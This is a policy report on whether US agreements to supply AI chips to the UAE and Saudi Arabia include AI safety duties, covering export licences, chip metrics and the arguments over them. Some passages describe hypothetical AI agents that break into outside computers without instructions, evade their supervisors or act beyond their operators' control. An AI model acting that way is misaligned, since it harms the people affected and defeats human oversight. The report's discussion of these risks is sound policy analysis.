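# AI safety obligations and their absence in US agreements to supply AI chips to partner states

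## AI chips, export licences and what counts as an AI safety obligation

In May 2025 the United States agreed to give the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia much greater access to its most powerful AI chips. It has received promises in return about Chinese equipment, diversion (the unauthorised transfer of chips, or of their use, to a barred country, company or person), the partners' own export controls, and investment in the United States. Most of the texts remain unpublished. Nothing in the public record obliges anyone to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, report serious AI incidents or limit very large training runs. People who work on export controls and AI policy disagree about whether chip deals should include such duties and, if so, who should carry them. This section explains what the chips do, how US export licences work, and how AI safety duties differ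 from similar-sounding ones.

### Why the chips matter, and why Washington controls them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes huge amounts of text and other data. The arithmetic is simple, but there is a great deal of it. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at best 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to IFP's think-tank report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take a single H100 about 1,600 years. Fifty thousand H100s working together would need twelve days at their rated speed, and in practice perhaps two or three times that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

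The biggest AI data center in the world in May 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly held around 200,000 H100s. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) sorted chip deals by risk according to the number of chips. They thought tens of thousands of chips over two to three years would be manageable if the main worry is keeping frontier development (work on models at or near the highest level of capability) in the United States. They cautioned, however, that this many chips is already enough for nuclear weapons modelling. They thought more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put a Gulf company on the way to frontier-scale data centers. That threshold is probably out of date, because frontier data centers keep growing.

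American firms design most of these chips. Nvidia leads, AMD competes with it, and Google and Amazon design their own processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calls graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells, the state of the art for AI work. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, largely in Taiwan, so a chip bound for Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. US export law still covers it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends that law to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software.

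The first US export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, were aimed at China. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on commercial and dual-use goods, extended them to many more countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The reasons BIS gave in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) were about China's military. BIS argued that advanced models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

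Besides BIS and Nvidia, six organisations appear throughout the story:

- G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group that builds data centers and AI services.
- Core42 is G42's cloud computing business.
- MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment fund for AI, with state backing.
- Humain is Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The first phase of its reported deal allowed it 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.
- Microsoft, the US software and cloud company, is G42's partner. In May 2024 the two announced a $1 billion technology investment in Kenya, which The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* treats as a sign of both the promise and the danger of such partnerships.
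- OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, trains frontier models and needs data centers to run them.

### How an export licence works

Take an exporter who wants to ship 10,000 H100s to a data center in Abu Dhabi. The exporter begins with the item. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, and advanced AI chips fall mainly under 3A090 (computers that contain them fall under 4A090). Whether a chip belongs there depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP. To find it, take the chip's rated speed in trillions of operations a second and multiply by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For the H100:

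1,979 × 8 = 15,832

If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, BIS takes the highest product of speed and length as the chip's TPP. BIS multiplies the two because chips run faster on shorter numbers, so speed alone would give one chip several different ratings. The H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has the same TPP as the H100, almost ten times the control threshold.

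TPP is a rather poor way to compare chips of different generations, as IFP points out. Nvidia's newer B300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 54,000 by IFP's figures, or 3.4 times the H200's. But in December 2025, when IFP wrote, developers did not yet seem to be using the 4-bit mode to speed up the training of large models. With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H200.

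Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups by letter and number. Group D:5 holds countries under a US arms embargo, including China, while D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise other security or missile concerns. Group A:5 holds close partners. The written rule requires a licence to export the more powerful class of AI chip to any country, but BIS enforces this only for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operate. This gap dates from May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide framework for chip exports, and promised a replacement. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in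 July 2026 that no replacement was coming.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5. That change alone would have ended the enforced licence requirement for most chip shipments to the UAE, but BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the requirement in force there, with an exception for named recipients.

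Under the UAE rule, an exporter needs no licence if the final recipient and every end user of the chips appear on a list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the export regulations. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* reproduces the version current in August 2026, which covers UAE government agencies, G42, Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries. MGX is not on the list, but BIS has announced that it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

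Some end uses, such as certain weapons programmes, require a licence even when the chip, the country and the customer would not. Being on the UAE list does not remove this requirement.

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS and must state the combined TPP of the chips, according to the application rules on CustomsMobile. For 10,000 H100s, the total is about 158 million. BIS then reviews the application under one of three standing policies, which are a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, and case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved exports of H200-class chips to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth.

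The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also attach conditions to a licence, and breaching them can bring penalties or the loss of the licence. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), concerns China, so it is not a model for a deal with a partner, but it shows in unusual detail what BIS asks for. An applicant who wants case-by-case review must certify that the recipient will screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network by someone who never owns or receives them. The applicant must also list remote users with ties to any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the goods.

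The laboratory tests the chip's TPP, memory and connection speed, but no one tests an AI model. The rule mentions AI training only as one of the services that the data center must keep unauthorised customers from using.

Finally, there are two kinds of exemption. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence, provided it follows the exception's standing terms. Under the second, looser kind, no licence requirement applies. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) distinguishes the two, which matters because the companies on the UAE list receive AI chips under the second.

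AI safety terms cannot be written into an export licence if the shipment does not need one. For a shipment to G42 today, Washington would have to put such terms elsewhere, perhaps in the agreement between the two governments or in the requirements for staying on the list. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so the question will come up again soon. A licence condition remains possible for shipments to MGX or Humain.

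### Security, safety and responsible AI

Officials and companies often describe the same chip deal as "safe", "secure" and "responsible". These words mean different things, and a deal can be one without being another.

A security condition is a binding duty meant to keep chips, computing power or model weights out of the wrong hands. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy list typical conditions: cutting ownership ties to China, removing Huawei equipment, meeting US cybersecurity standards, asking Washington before re-exporting a chip, and regularly reporting where the chips are. A safety obligation is a binding duty meant to prevent large-scale harm from an AI system itself or from its misuse. "Responsible AI" principles are statements of good conduct, usually about fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. Companies and governments mostly adopt them voluntarily.

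In this example, the Abu Dhabi data center described earlier has grown to 100,000 chips. The UAE is the host state. One company, the operator, runs the computing service and rents most of the capacity to an American developer of frontier models.

Suppose a data centre has excellent security. Its racks contain no Chinese hardware, its operator knows every customer, and BIS receives its location reports on time. If a developer that is an authorised tenant trains a new model there and releases it without checking whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, the release breaks no security condition.

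Now suppose that the developer gives notice of the training run, tests the model, shares the results with a government body and promptly reports anything that goes wrong. Meanwhile, the operator rents its spare chips to a shell company that fronts for a barred Chinese customer. The operator has breached the security conditions even though the developer has met its safety obligations.

Or the operator may take its responsible AI charter seriously, auditing a hiring tool for bias and giving rejected applicants a way to appeal. These measures may be worthwhile, but they don't expose the shell company or show what the new model can do. An operator and a developer could also meet every security condition and safety obligation while the hiring tool continues to discriminate.

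A rough test separates security conditions from safety obligations. If the only people with access to the chips and models are those Washington wants to have it, a security condition has achieved its purpose. A safety obligation is still needed, because an authorised developer can build a dangerous system by accident and an ordinary customer can misuse one.

Some measures serve both security and safety. Identity checks on customers do, and so does protecting weights from theft, since a thief can strip out a model's safeguards. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also propose to stop Chinese customers from using exported chips remotely to train advanced models. This is a security measure because it depends on who the customer is, and a Saudi or American customer could carry out the same training run. Akin Gump's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* quotes a BIS press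 release on the UAE's commitment to "preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology", which is probably also a security obligation. "Misuse" could cover a dangerous model, but without a stated duty to test or report, it is hard to see what would count as a breach.

### Three candidate duties

The debate over adding safety obligations to chip agreements is mostly about three duties. Each could fall on the host state, the operator or the developer, and each needs someone to receive the information.

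The first obligation is to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before deployment. The developer or an independent body would check whether a model can, for example, give real help with a biological or chemical weapon, break into computer systems, or evade the people supervising it. A weak version of the obligation requires only running the tests and handing over the results, while a stronger one forbids release until the developer has dealt with what the tests found.

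The second obligation is to report serious incidents, which would mean telling a named authority, within a fixed time, when an AI system has caused large-scale harm or come close to it. An AI agent attacking outside computers without instructions would be one such incident. Reporting a missing crate of chips would be a security obligation instead, because it concerns diversion.

The third duty applies to training runs above a computing threshold. It can require the developer or operator to notify an authority before the run begins, or it can prohibit the run, either altogether or without permission. The threshold refers to the total operations in a run, whereas TPP measures how fast a chip can perform them. At their rated speed, the 100,000 H100s in the example would pass 10²⁶ operations in about six days. The same chips could be used to answer customers' questions for years without coming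 near a threshold for a single training run. Counting chips under an export licence therefore doesn't show whether they are being used for a large training run or to serve customers.

These duties are meant to prevent two broad kinds of catastrophe: people using a model to cause mass casualties or cripple essential systems, and a model acting beyond its operators' control. BIS already justifies its chip controls partly by the first kind, citing weapons of mass destruction. But it responds by deciding who gets the chips, while the three duties concern what those who have the chips build with them.

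## What the chip agreements of 2024–2026 require and what they leave out

Advanced American AI chips reach the UAE and Saudi Arabia under five main instruments: a contract between two companies, two understandings between governments, a pair of export licences and a federal regulation. Only the regulation is public in full. The parties have described the other four in press releases and fact sheets, most of them a few paragraphs long, so the full texts could contain duties that the parties haven't disclosed. That makes it hard to prove that nobody agreed to test models, report AI incidents or limit training runs. The governments' announcements were almost entirely about security and money.

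### The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which gave it a minority stake and a board seat. G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Because G42 had past ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms, the two companies signed a binding security agreement with input from the US and UAE governments. They named it the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although no government is a party. The text is unpublished, but *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reconstructs its main terms from company statements and press reports.

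Microsoft and G42 must both comply with US export control law, raise their security standards and guard against the diversion of Microsoft's technology. Microsoft has said that G42 will check its customers' identities and keep Chinese entities out. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. The agreement provides for financial penalties and for arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to sue in Emirati courts. The US government is not a party to the contract, so it would presumably have to put pressure on G42 through export licences.

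In some of its best-known moves away from China, G42 removed Huawei equipment, sold its stakes in several Chinese technology companies and began screening business partners against a US government list. Chavez treats all of these as voluntary decisions rather than duties under this agreement. If he is right, G42 could reverse them without breaching the contract, though doing so would probably cause trouble with the US government.

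The agreement also seems to cover only the Azure systems that Microsoft runs inside G42's data centers. In September 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to one such facility, with limits on who could use them and how. G42 projects built on other companies' technology appear to fall outside the agreement, as do some that use Microsoft's technology without Microsoft operating it.

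Microsoft and G42 presented the agreement as a commitment to responsible AI as well as security, so the text might include a promise to test models. But that promise would apply only to one company's cloud, and the only body known to review compliance is a committee of the two companies.

### The US–UAE framework of May 2025

The second instrument, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, is between governments and covers far more chips. The two countries signed it during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. Neither government has published the text, so it is unclear how far the framework is legally binding.

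According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to investing in, building or financing data centers in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also committed to bringing its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology.

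The Commerce Department's summary, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, describes what the United States will do under the agreement. It will help with a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. (Gigawatts measure the electrical power that a data center can draw.) The summary also mentions "robust US security standards and other efforts to responsibly deploy AI infrastructure". No other wording in the official accounts comes closer to a safety obligation than the phrase about responsible deployment, but it requires no specific action, sets no deadline and doesn't require anyone to report to an authority.

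A separate release on the Commerce Department's website describes the security conditions the two governments want to place on access. They will strengthen customer identity checks and reserve the computing power for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers.

Emirati officials have used broader language. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, promised "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI" in the *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025). His embassy's page, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, describes the framework as a new global benchmark for securing AI models, semiconductors and data. Neither the ambassador nor the embassy mentions a duty to find out what a model can do.

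The number of chips is uncertain too. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites unnamed sources for a figure of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The White House and the Commerce Department gave no number in their summaries. Chavez divides the reported total into about 100,000 chips a year for G42 and 400,000 for American companies building in the UAE, but cautions that the duration and final quantity are unsettled.

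If each chip were a B300, worth about 2.3 H100s, G42's share alone would come to 460,000 H100-equivalents in two years, above the 400,000 threshold that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy set. The framework, as reported, would therefore supply enough computing power to make duties on testing and training runs relevant, even if G42 never used it to train a frontier model.

The US and UAE had promised to set up a working group within 30 days, but it did not hold its first interagency meeting until March 26, 2026, ten months after the deal. UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reproduces the press release, which lists the group's business as export controls, investment screening and other ways to protect technology. American officials said that the UAE would keep its access to chips as long as it could demonstrate "security compliance". The Emirati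 side wanted closer alignment with US standards while "preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", a phrase that may matter if Washington asks for more.

Both sides also praised G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the company's system for handling sensitive American technology. G42 is improving the system to meet "jointly agreed security and governance requirements". G42 and its US partners are also considering a shared monitoring tool that would let them see more of what goes on. "Governance" could cover many things, but the release does not mention model testing, AI incidents or training runs.

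### The Saudi memorandum and the November 2025 licences

On November 18, 2025, six months after the UAE reached its own understanding with the United States, President Trump received Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman in Washington, and the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes the memorandum in one sentence, saying that it gives Saudi Arabia access to leading American systems while protecting US technology from foreign influence. When a reporter asked for more, the White House said it had no further details to give (Kelley, 2025, *U.S. and Saudi Arabia commit to new AI agreement*).

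The next day Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign 'Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership'* (2025). The two governments have not made clear whether this is the memorandum under another name or a second document. Their joint statement, carried in Al Riyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia, the US Issue Joint Statement*, covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, data centers, national capabilities and investment. It refers to "shared security commitments" without listing any. Saudi Arabia is not publicly known to have promised, as the UAE did, to match each data center at home with one in the United States, although the crown prince raised his country's general investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion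 during the visit.

In the same month, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that the United States had approved G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. For Humain, that was almost double the 18,000 chips in the first phase of its deal with Nvidia.

If each GB300 counts as one B300, 35,000 of them have about the computing power of 80,000 H100s. At their rated speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little over a week, or perhaps two or three weeks in practice. The licences cover far fewer chips than the reported half a million a year, but enough for a threshold on training runs to apply.

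The approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not list. It said BIS "is engaging with the companies" about the requirements and would monitor compliance. The present tense suggests that some details were still open at the time of the announcement.

A month earlier, Chavez had predicted that such licences, for both countries, would bar Chinese technology and personnel and require operators to keep logs, allow audits and admit American inspectors. His forecast was based on public reporting, so the terms BIS eventually wrote may differ. It is the most detailed public indication of those terms, and all of its items are security conditions.

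### The UAE rule of July 2026

Fourteen months after the framework, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned part of it into regulation. The UAE rule took effect on July 10, 2026, the day BIS released it for public inspection, and appeared in the Federal Register on July 14. BIS did not invite comments beforehand, because US export control law exempts such rules from the usual procedure. Anyone who wanted safety terms in the rule had no formal chance to ask for them before it took effect.

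BIS gives defence as its first reason. The United States made the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, and BIS says the country played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military operation against Iran. BIS also cites the UAE's controls on sensitive trade, which it considers among the best in the region. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country to help stop smuggling networks.

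BIS also cites Emirati direct investment in the United States, which it values at more than $1 trillion. The White House had put it at $35 billion for 2023, so BIS is probably counting the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has pledged to invest over ten years. BIS's reasons do not include how the UAE or its companies will manage the risks of advanced AI models.

The approved-entity list has three parts:

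- UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned corporations and government contractors cannot rely on this approval.
- G42 and Core42 can receive the chips, but the list gives them no access to other sensitive goods under the licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI can receive both, and so can their subsidiaries. BIS expects them to use the licence exception for items such as thermal cameras to guard their data centers.

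A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to notify the company. For the licence exception, BIS will judge each case by US national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply and its record so far. Applicants for licence-free chips go through the same procedure, but BIS does not specify a separate test for them. The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps consider model testing under "national security", but the rule gives applicants no reason to expect this.

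The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two companies must reapply to stay on the list if they have not become US companies by then. But under a note to the list in the regulation itself, the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice, and the note does not mention becoming a US company. On a literal reading, G42 could reincorporate in Delaware in March and still need BIS to act before April 6. The approvals of the government agencies and the eight American companies have no expiry date.

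BIS did not define "U.S. companies". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control specialists had never seen such a clause and did not know how seriously to take it. The clause might require only incorporation in an American state. It might instead require G42 to sell a majority stake to an American firm, or to place the most sensitive parts of its business under American control with a separate board. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had held exploratory talks about such a sale. G42 said only that it already has substantial ties to the United States and will comply with all applicable requirements.

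The same specialists offered several explanations for the deadline: Washington may want a way out if chips or know-how start reaching China, something to trade when it next discusses the investment pledge, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. None of these explanations concerns the safety of AI models. But April 2027 is the only date in the public record on which the United States can change the terms without breaking a promise.

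Saudi Arabia has no equivalent rule. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi licence can be revoked for a specific product or user and "may be ephemeral", whereas the UAE has a standing status. On paper, BIS therefore has more room to attach new conditions to Saudi purchases than to Emirati ones. BIS expects the UAE rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers, and it could have set terms on each of them.

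The UAE rule contains no AI safety obligations, but it also contains hardly any security conditions for chip recipients. It does not require G42 to keep logs, admit inspectors or remove Chinese equipment. The general bans on certain end uses and end users still apply, and every end user has to be on the list, but the rule imposes little else. G42 has plainly promised Washington more than this, so the promises must be in the licences, the framework or some other unpublished undertaking. Because the detailed terms are kept outside the rule, its lack of safety obligations proves less than it seems to.

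The rule shows that BIS thought a list of trusted recipients was worth putting into public law. BIS has kept to that approach. Its remote access rule of November 2026 again requires a licence for chips going to the UAE and exempts preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### Deals with other partners

The United States has agreed to work on AI safety with other countries, but in a different kind of agreement. In September and October 2025 it signed Technology Prosperity Deals with the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. All three are published memoranda that are not legally binding. Each provides for cooperation between the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, and the partner's institute (the AI Security Institute in Britain and the AI Safety Institutes in Japan and South Korea).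 The institutes are to work on standards, ways of measuring AI models, and a better understanding of what the most capable models can do.

That is real safety work, and nothing published about the Gulf agreements describes anything like it. It is still not a safety obligation, because no developer has to submit a model to either institute, report an incident or give notice of a training run. The three deals also had little to do with permission to buy chips. Britain, Japan and South Korea were already in Country Group A:5, so BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement on ordinary shipments to them, and the United States was not offering chips in exchange for the cooperation.

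The comparison is awkward for Washington because CAISI and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department. The department that licensed chips for G42 and Humain has its own specialists in testing models, and it had just arranged for them to work with three foreign governments. The reason for the difference may be innocent, since each of those governments already had an institute for CAISI to work with. But a clause on cooperation would have been easy to add, and neither the Emirati nor the Saudi announcements include one.

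Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, involves a wider group of countries. Its December 2025 declaration is a non-binding political statement. The signatories want to reduce risky dependencies, from minerals through chips to data centers, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. "Trusted" technology here means technology from dependable suppliers. The declaration creates no duty to test models, report AI incidents or limit training runs. The UAE and the United States have agreed to work together under the initiative, according to the press release from their March 2026 working group.

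Also in March 2026, a draft US rule came to light that would have tied large chip orders to investment in the United States and to assurances from the buyer's government. It would have made something like the Gulf bargain a general system. The assurances could also have included safety duties, since a foreign government would have had to sign them before the chips left. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not adopt the plan, and the broad new rule it issued in November focused on remote access and the risk of diversion. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) summarises the changes, which do not include a general exchange of chips for investment.

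### What the unpublished terms could contain

The table compares each instrument with the three safety duties. "Absent" means that the text is public and does not include the duty. "Unpublished" means that only summaries or reports are public, and none of them mentions the duty.

| Instrument | Parties | Testing frontier models | Reporting serious AI incidents | Notifying or limiting large training runs |
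|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement, 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |
| AI Acceleration Partnership, May 2025 | US and UAE | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |
| AI memorandum and Strategic AI Partnership, November 2025 | US and Saudi Arabia | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |
| Chip licences, November 2025 | US approvals for G42 and Humain | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |
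| UAE rule, July 2026 | US regulation | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text |
| Technology Prosperity Deals, 2025 | US with the UK, Japan and South Korea | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025 | US and partner states | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text | Absent from the public text |
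| Draft chip rule, March 2026 (not adopted) | US regulation | Text unpublished | Text unpublished | Text unpublished |

No duty is marked "present" anywhere. Among the unpublished texts, the November 2025 licences are the most likely to contain a safety obligation, because they bind particular companies and the Commerce Department has confirmed that they contain requirements it did not describe. It is unclear how much "rigorous security and reporting requirements" could cover.

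Incident reporting would fit most easily into these agreements. Suppose an AI agent running in Humain's data center breaks into another company's computers without instructions. Humain would have to tell BIS if its licence required it to report any unauthorised cyber activity involving the chips, even if the drafter had Chinese hackers in mind. It would not have to if the licence covered only break-ins to its own systems. The broader clause is quite plausible, and it would cover some AI incidents by accident but miss others, such as a customer using a model to plan a biological attack.

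A licence could also reveal large training runs without limiting them. If operators must keep the logs that Chavez expected, an inspector might see that one customer had used 30,000 chips continuously for three weeks and conclude that it had trained a large model. But BIS would learn this only after the run, and only if it checked, and an approved customer would have done nothing wrong. BIS could require notice before such a run as a form of "reporting". A cap on the size of the run is harder to fit under either word, although BIS could impose one for security reasons, to keep frontier development in the United States.

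A testing requirement is the least likely of the three. Humain could carry out tests, since it plans to build its own language models as well as run data centers. But BIS's January 2026 conditions for chip sales to China, a much less trusted destination, include no model testing, and it would be odd for BIS to ask more of Humain on this point than of a Chinese buyer. The ambassador's promise of "safe" AI is also weak evidence against a testing requirement, because either government would probably have mentioned one when critics questioned the deals.

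The licences may well contain a reporting clause that overlaps with AI safety, but they probably do not require model testing. Neither point can be confirmed unless the terms are published, and US law generally keeps the details of export licences confidential.

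## The case for keeping the agreements to security and investment

The officials who made the chip agreements have mostly had to answer questions about China. They have said little about why the agreements should leave out model testing, incident reporting or limits on training runs, so the case for leaving these out comes largely from their reasons for making the deals at all. It has four premises:

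- Chinese access to American computing power is the main danger.
- A deal with few demands closes faster and is easier to enforce.
- American chips and models in use abroad give Washington lasting influence.
- American companies make the most capable models, so the United States can deal with the safety of those models at home.

If all four claims are true, a testing requirement in a Gulf agreement would use up time and goodwill and achieve very little. The claim about American companies matters most, because someone could accept the other three and still want the tests.

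### The danger from China

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has often argued for keeping the agreements to security and investment. In October 2025 he called himself "a China hawk" and described China as America's "main competition globally", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). On this view, what matters most about a chip in Abu Dhabi is whether a Chinese company can obtain it or rent time on it. Officials say the agreements address this risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the G42 deal had "strong security guarantees", as The Hill's *Trump walks 'geopolitical tightrope' in AI race* reports.

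Sacks has been less consistent about how serious the danger is. In Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*, from May 2025, he called Chinese access through the Gulf a concern "we have to take seriously". But in Riyadh he had said there was "not a risk" of a friend like Saudi Arabia letting the technology fall into the wrong hands, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. By March 2026 he was calling fears about Emirati diversion "bogus". *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports his argument that Iran would hardly be bombing the UAE if Emirati data centers were serving China. This argument is weak because Iran had other reasons to attack a close American partner during a war and probably doesn't know who rents computing time in Abu Dhabi.

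Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the better argument that the racks holding these chips weigh tonnes, so nobody can simply drive off with them. But a Chinese customer can rent the chips over a network without moving them. Smuggling may also be easier than Kratsios thinks. In the same month that Sacks dismissed the fears, the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others over an alleged scheme to divert American AI chips to China.

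With its remote access rule of November 2026, BIS wants to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centers must now find out who owns or controls their customers. Johnson mentions no requirement that customers who pass this check run safety tests.

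### Fewer demands and quicker deals

Sacks presented the Gulf deals as a race with China. He told Fox Business that China would have loved to make such deals, but "we got there first". More conditions would have prolonged the negotiations and given China more time to make an offer.

Safety obligations would also have given Washington more to check. BIS can fairly easily check whether chips are still in the right building, but it would need different expertise to judge a developer's test for bioweapon risk. The penalty for breaking a security condition is also simple. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that AI chips last only three to five years, so a buyer that breaks the terms can lose access to replacements.

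The deals moved slowly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that BIS approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain in November 2025, while G42 had sought 100,000 a year and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, only a first batch of unknown size had reached G42. The Commerce Department had reportedly pressed the UAE to honor its investment pledges before approving sales, and the State Department had hinted at worries about sensitive technology.

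Demands do seem to slow a deal down, but these delays were over money and security, so the existing terms had already slowed negotiations. Someone who wants to save time could just as well drop an investment pledge as refuse to add a testing duty.

The Iran war seems to have ended the delay for the UAE. After it began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House and pointed to the trade benefits India had gained as a Major Defense Partner, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. An American official said the UAE's decision to fight alongside the United States showed it was a reliable ally. If a war can speed up a deal this much, the number of conditions is probably not the main factor in how fast a deal closes.

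### American systems as a source of influence

The White House made its argument about influence in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the plan, the United States would export its "full AI technology stack", including chips, models, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The White House argued that failing to meet these countries' demand would be an "unforced error" that sends them to America's rivals. Sacks had made the same argument to Fox Business two months earlier, warning of a "Huawei Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

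On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an executive order to start the exports, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). Under the order, groups of companies can propose packages of chips, data center services, models and applications for particular countries. Each proposal must include measures for the security and cybersecurity of the models and comply with US export controls. Packages that the Commerce Department selects get priority for government support, which can include loans, equity investment and political risk insurance.

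Trump also wrote that he wanted American "governance models" to spread worldwide. The order does not require a group of companies to plan any safety testing, although "governance models" could have meant that.

The omission fits the administration's wider policy. In the Action Plan, the White House complains that international bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, but it makes an exception for biosecurity. The plan would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and the White House calls it essential that allies adopt such safeguards as they mature. So the administration accepts that at least one protection against AI-assisted bioweapons has to work abroad, but it has not made that protection a condition of chip sales.

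The Gulf governments cite their loyalty and investment in making their own case. Emirati ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba described the July 2026 rule as a continuation of "decades of deep and dependable" cooperation. The UAE also renewed its promise to match its data center building with investment in the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Adamson's *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (2025) reports that the country's AI minister has said it must be "careful with who we work with" and that it sides with Washington on AI.

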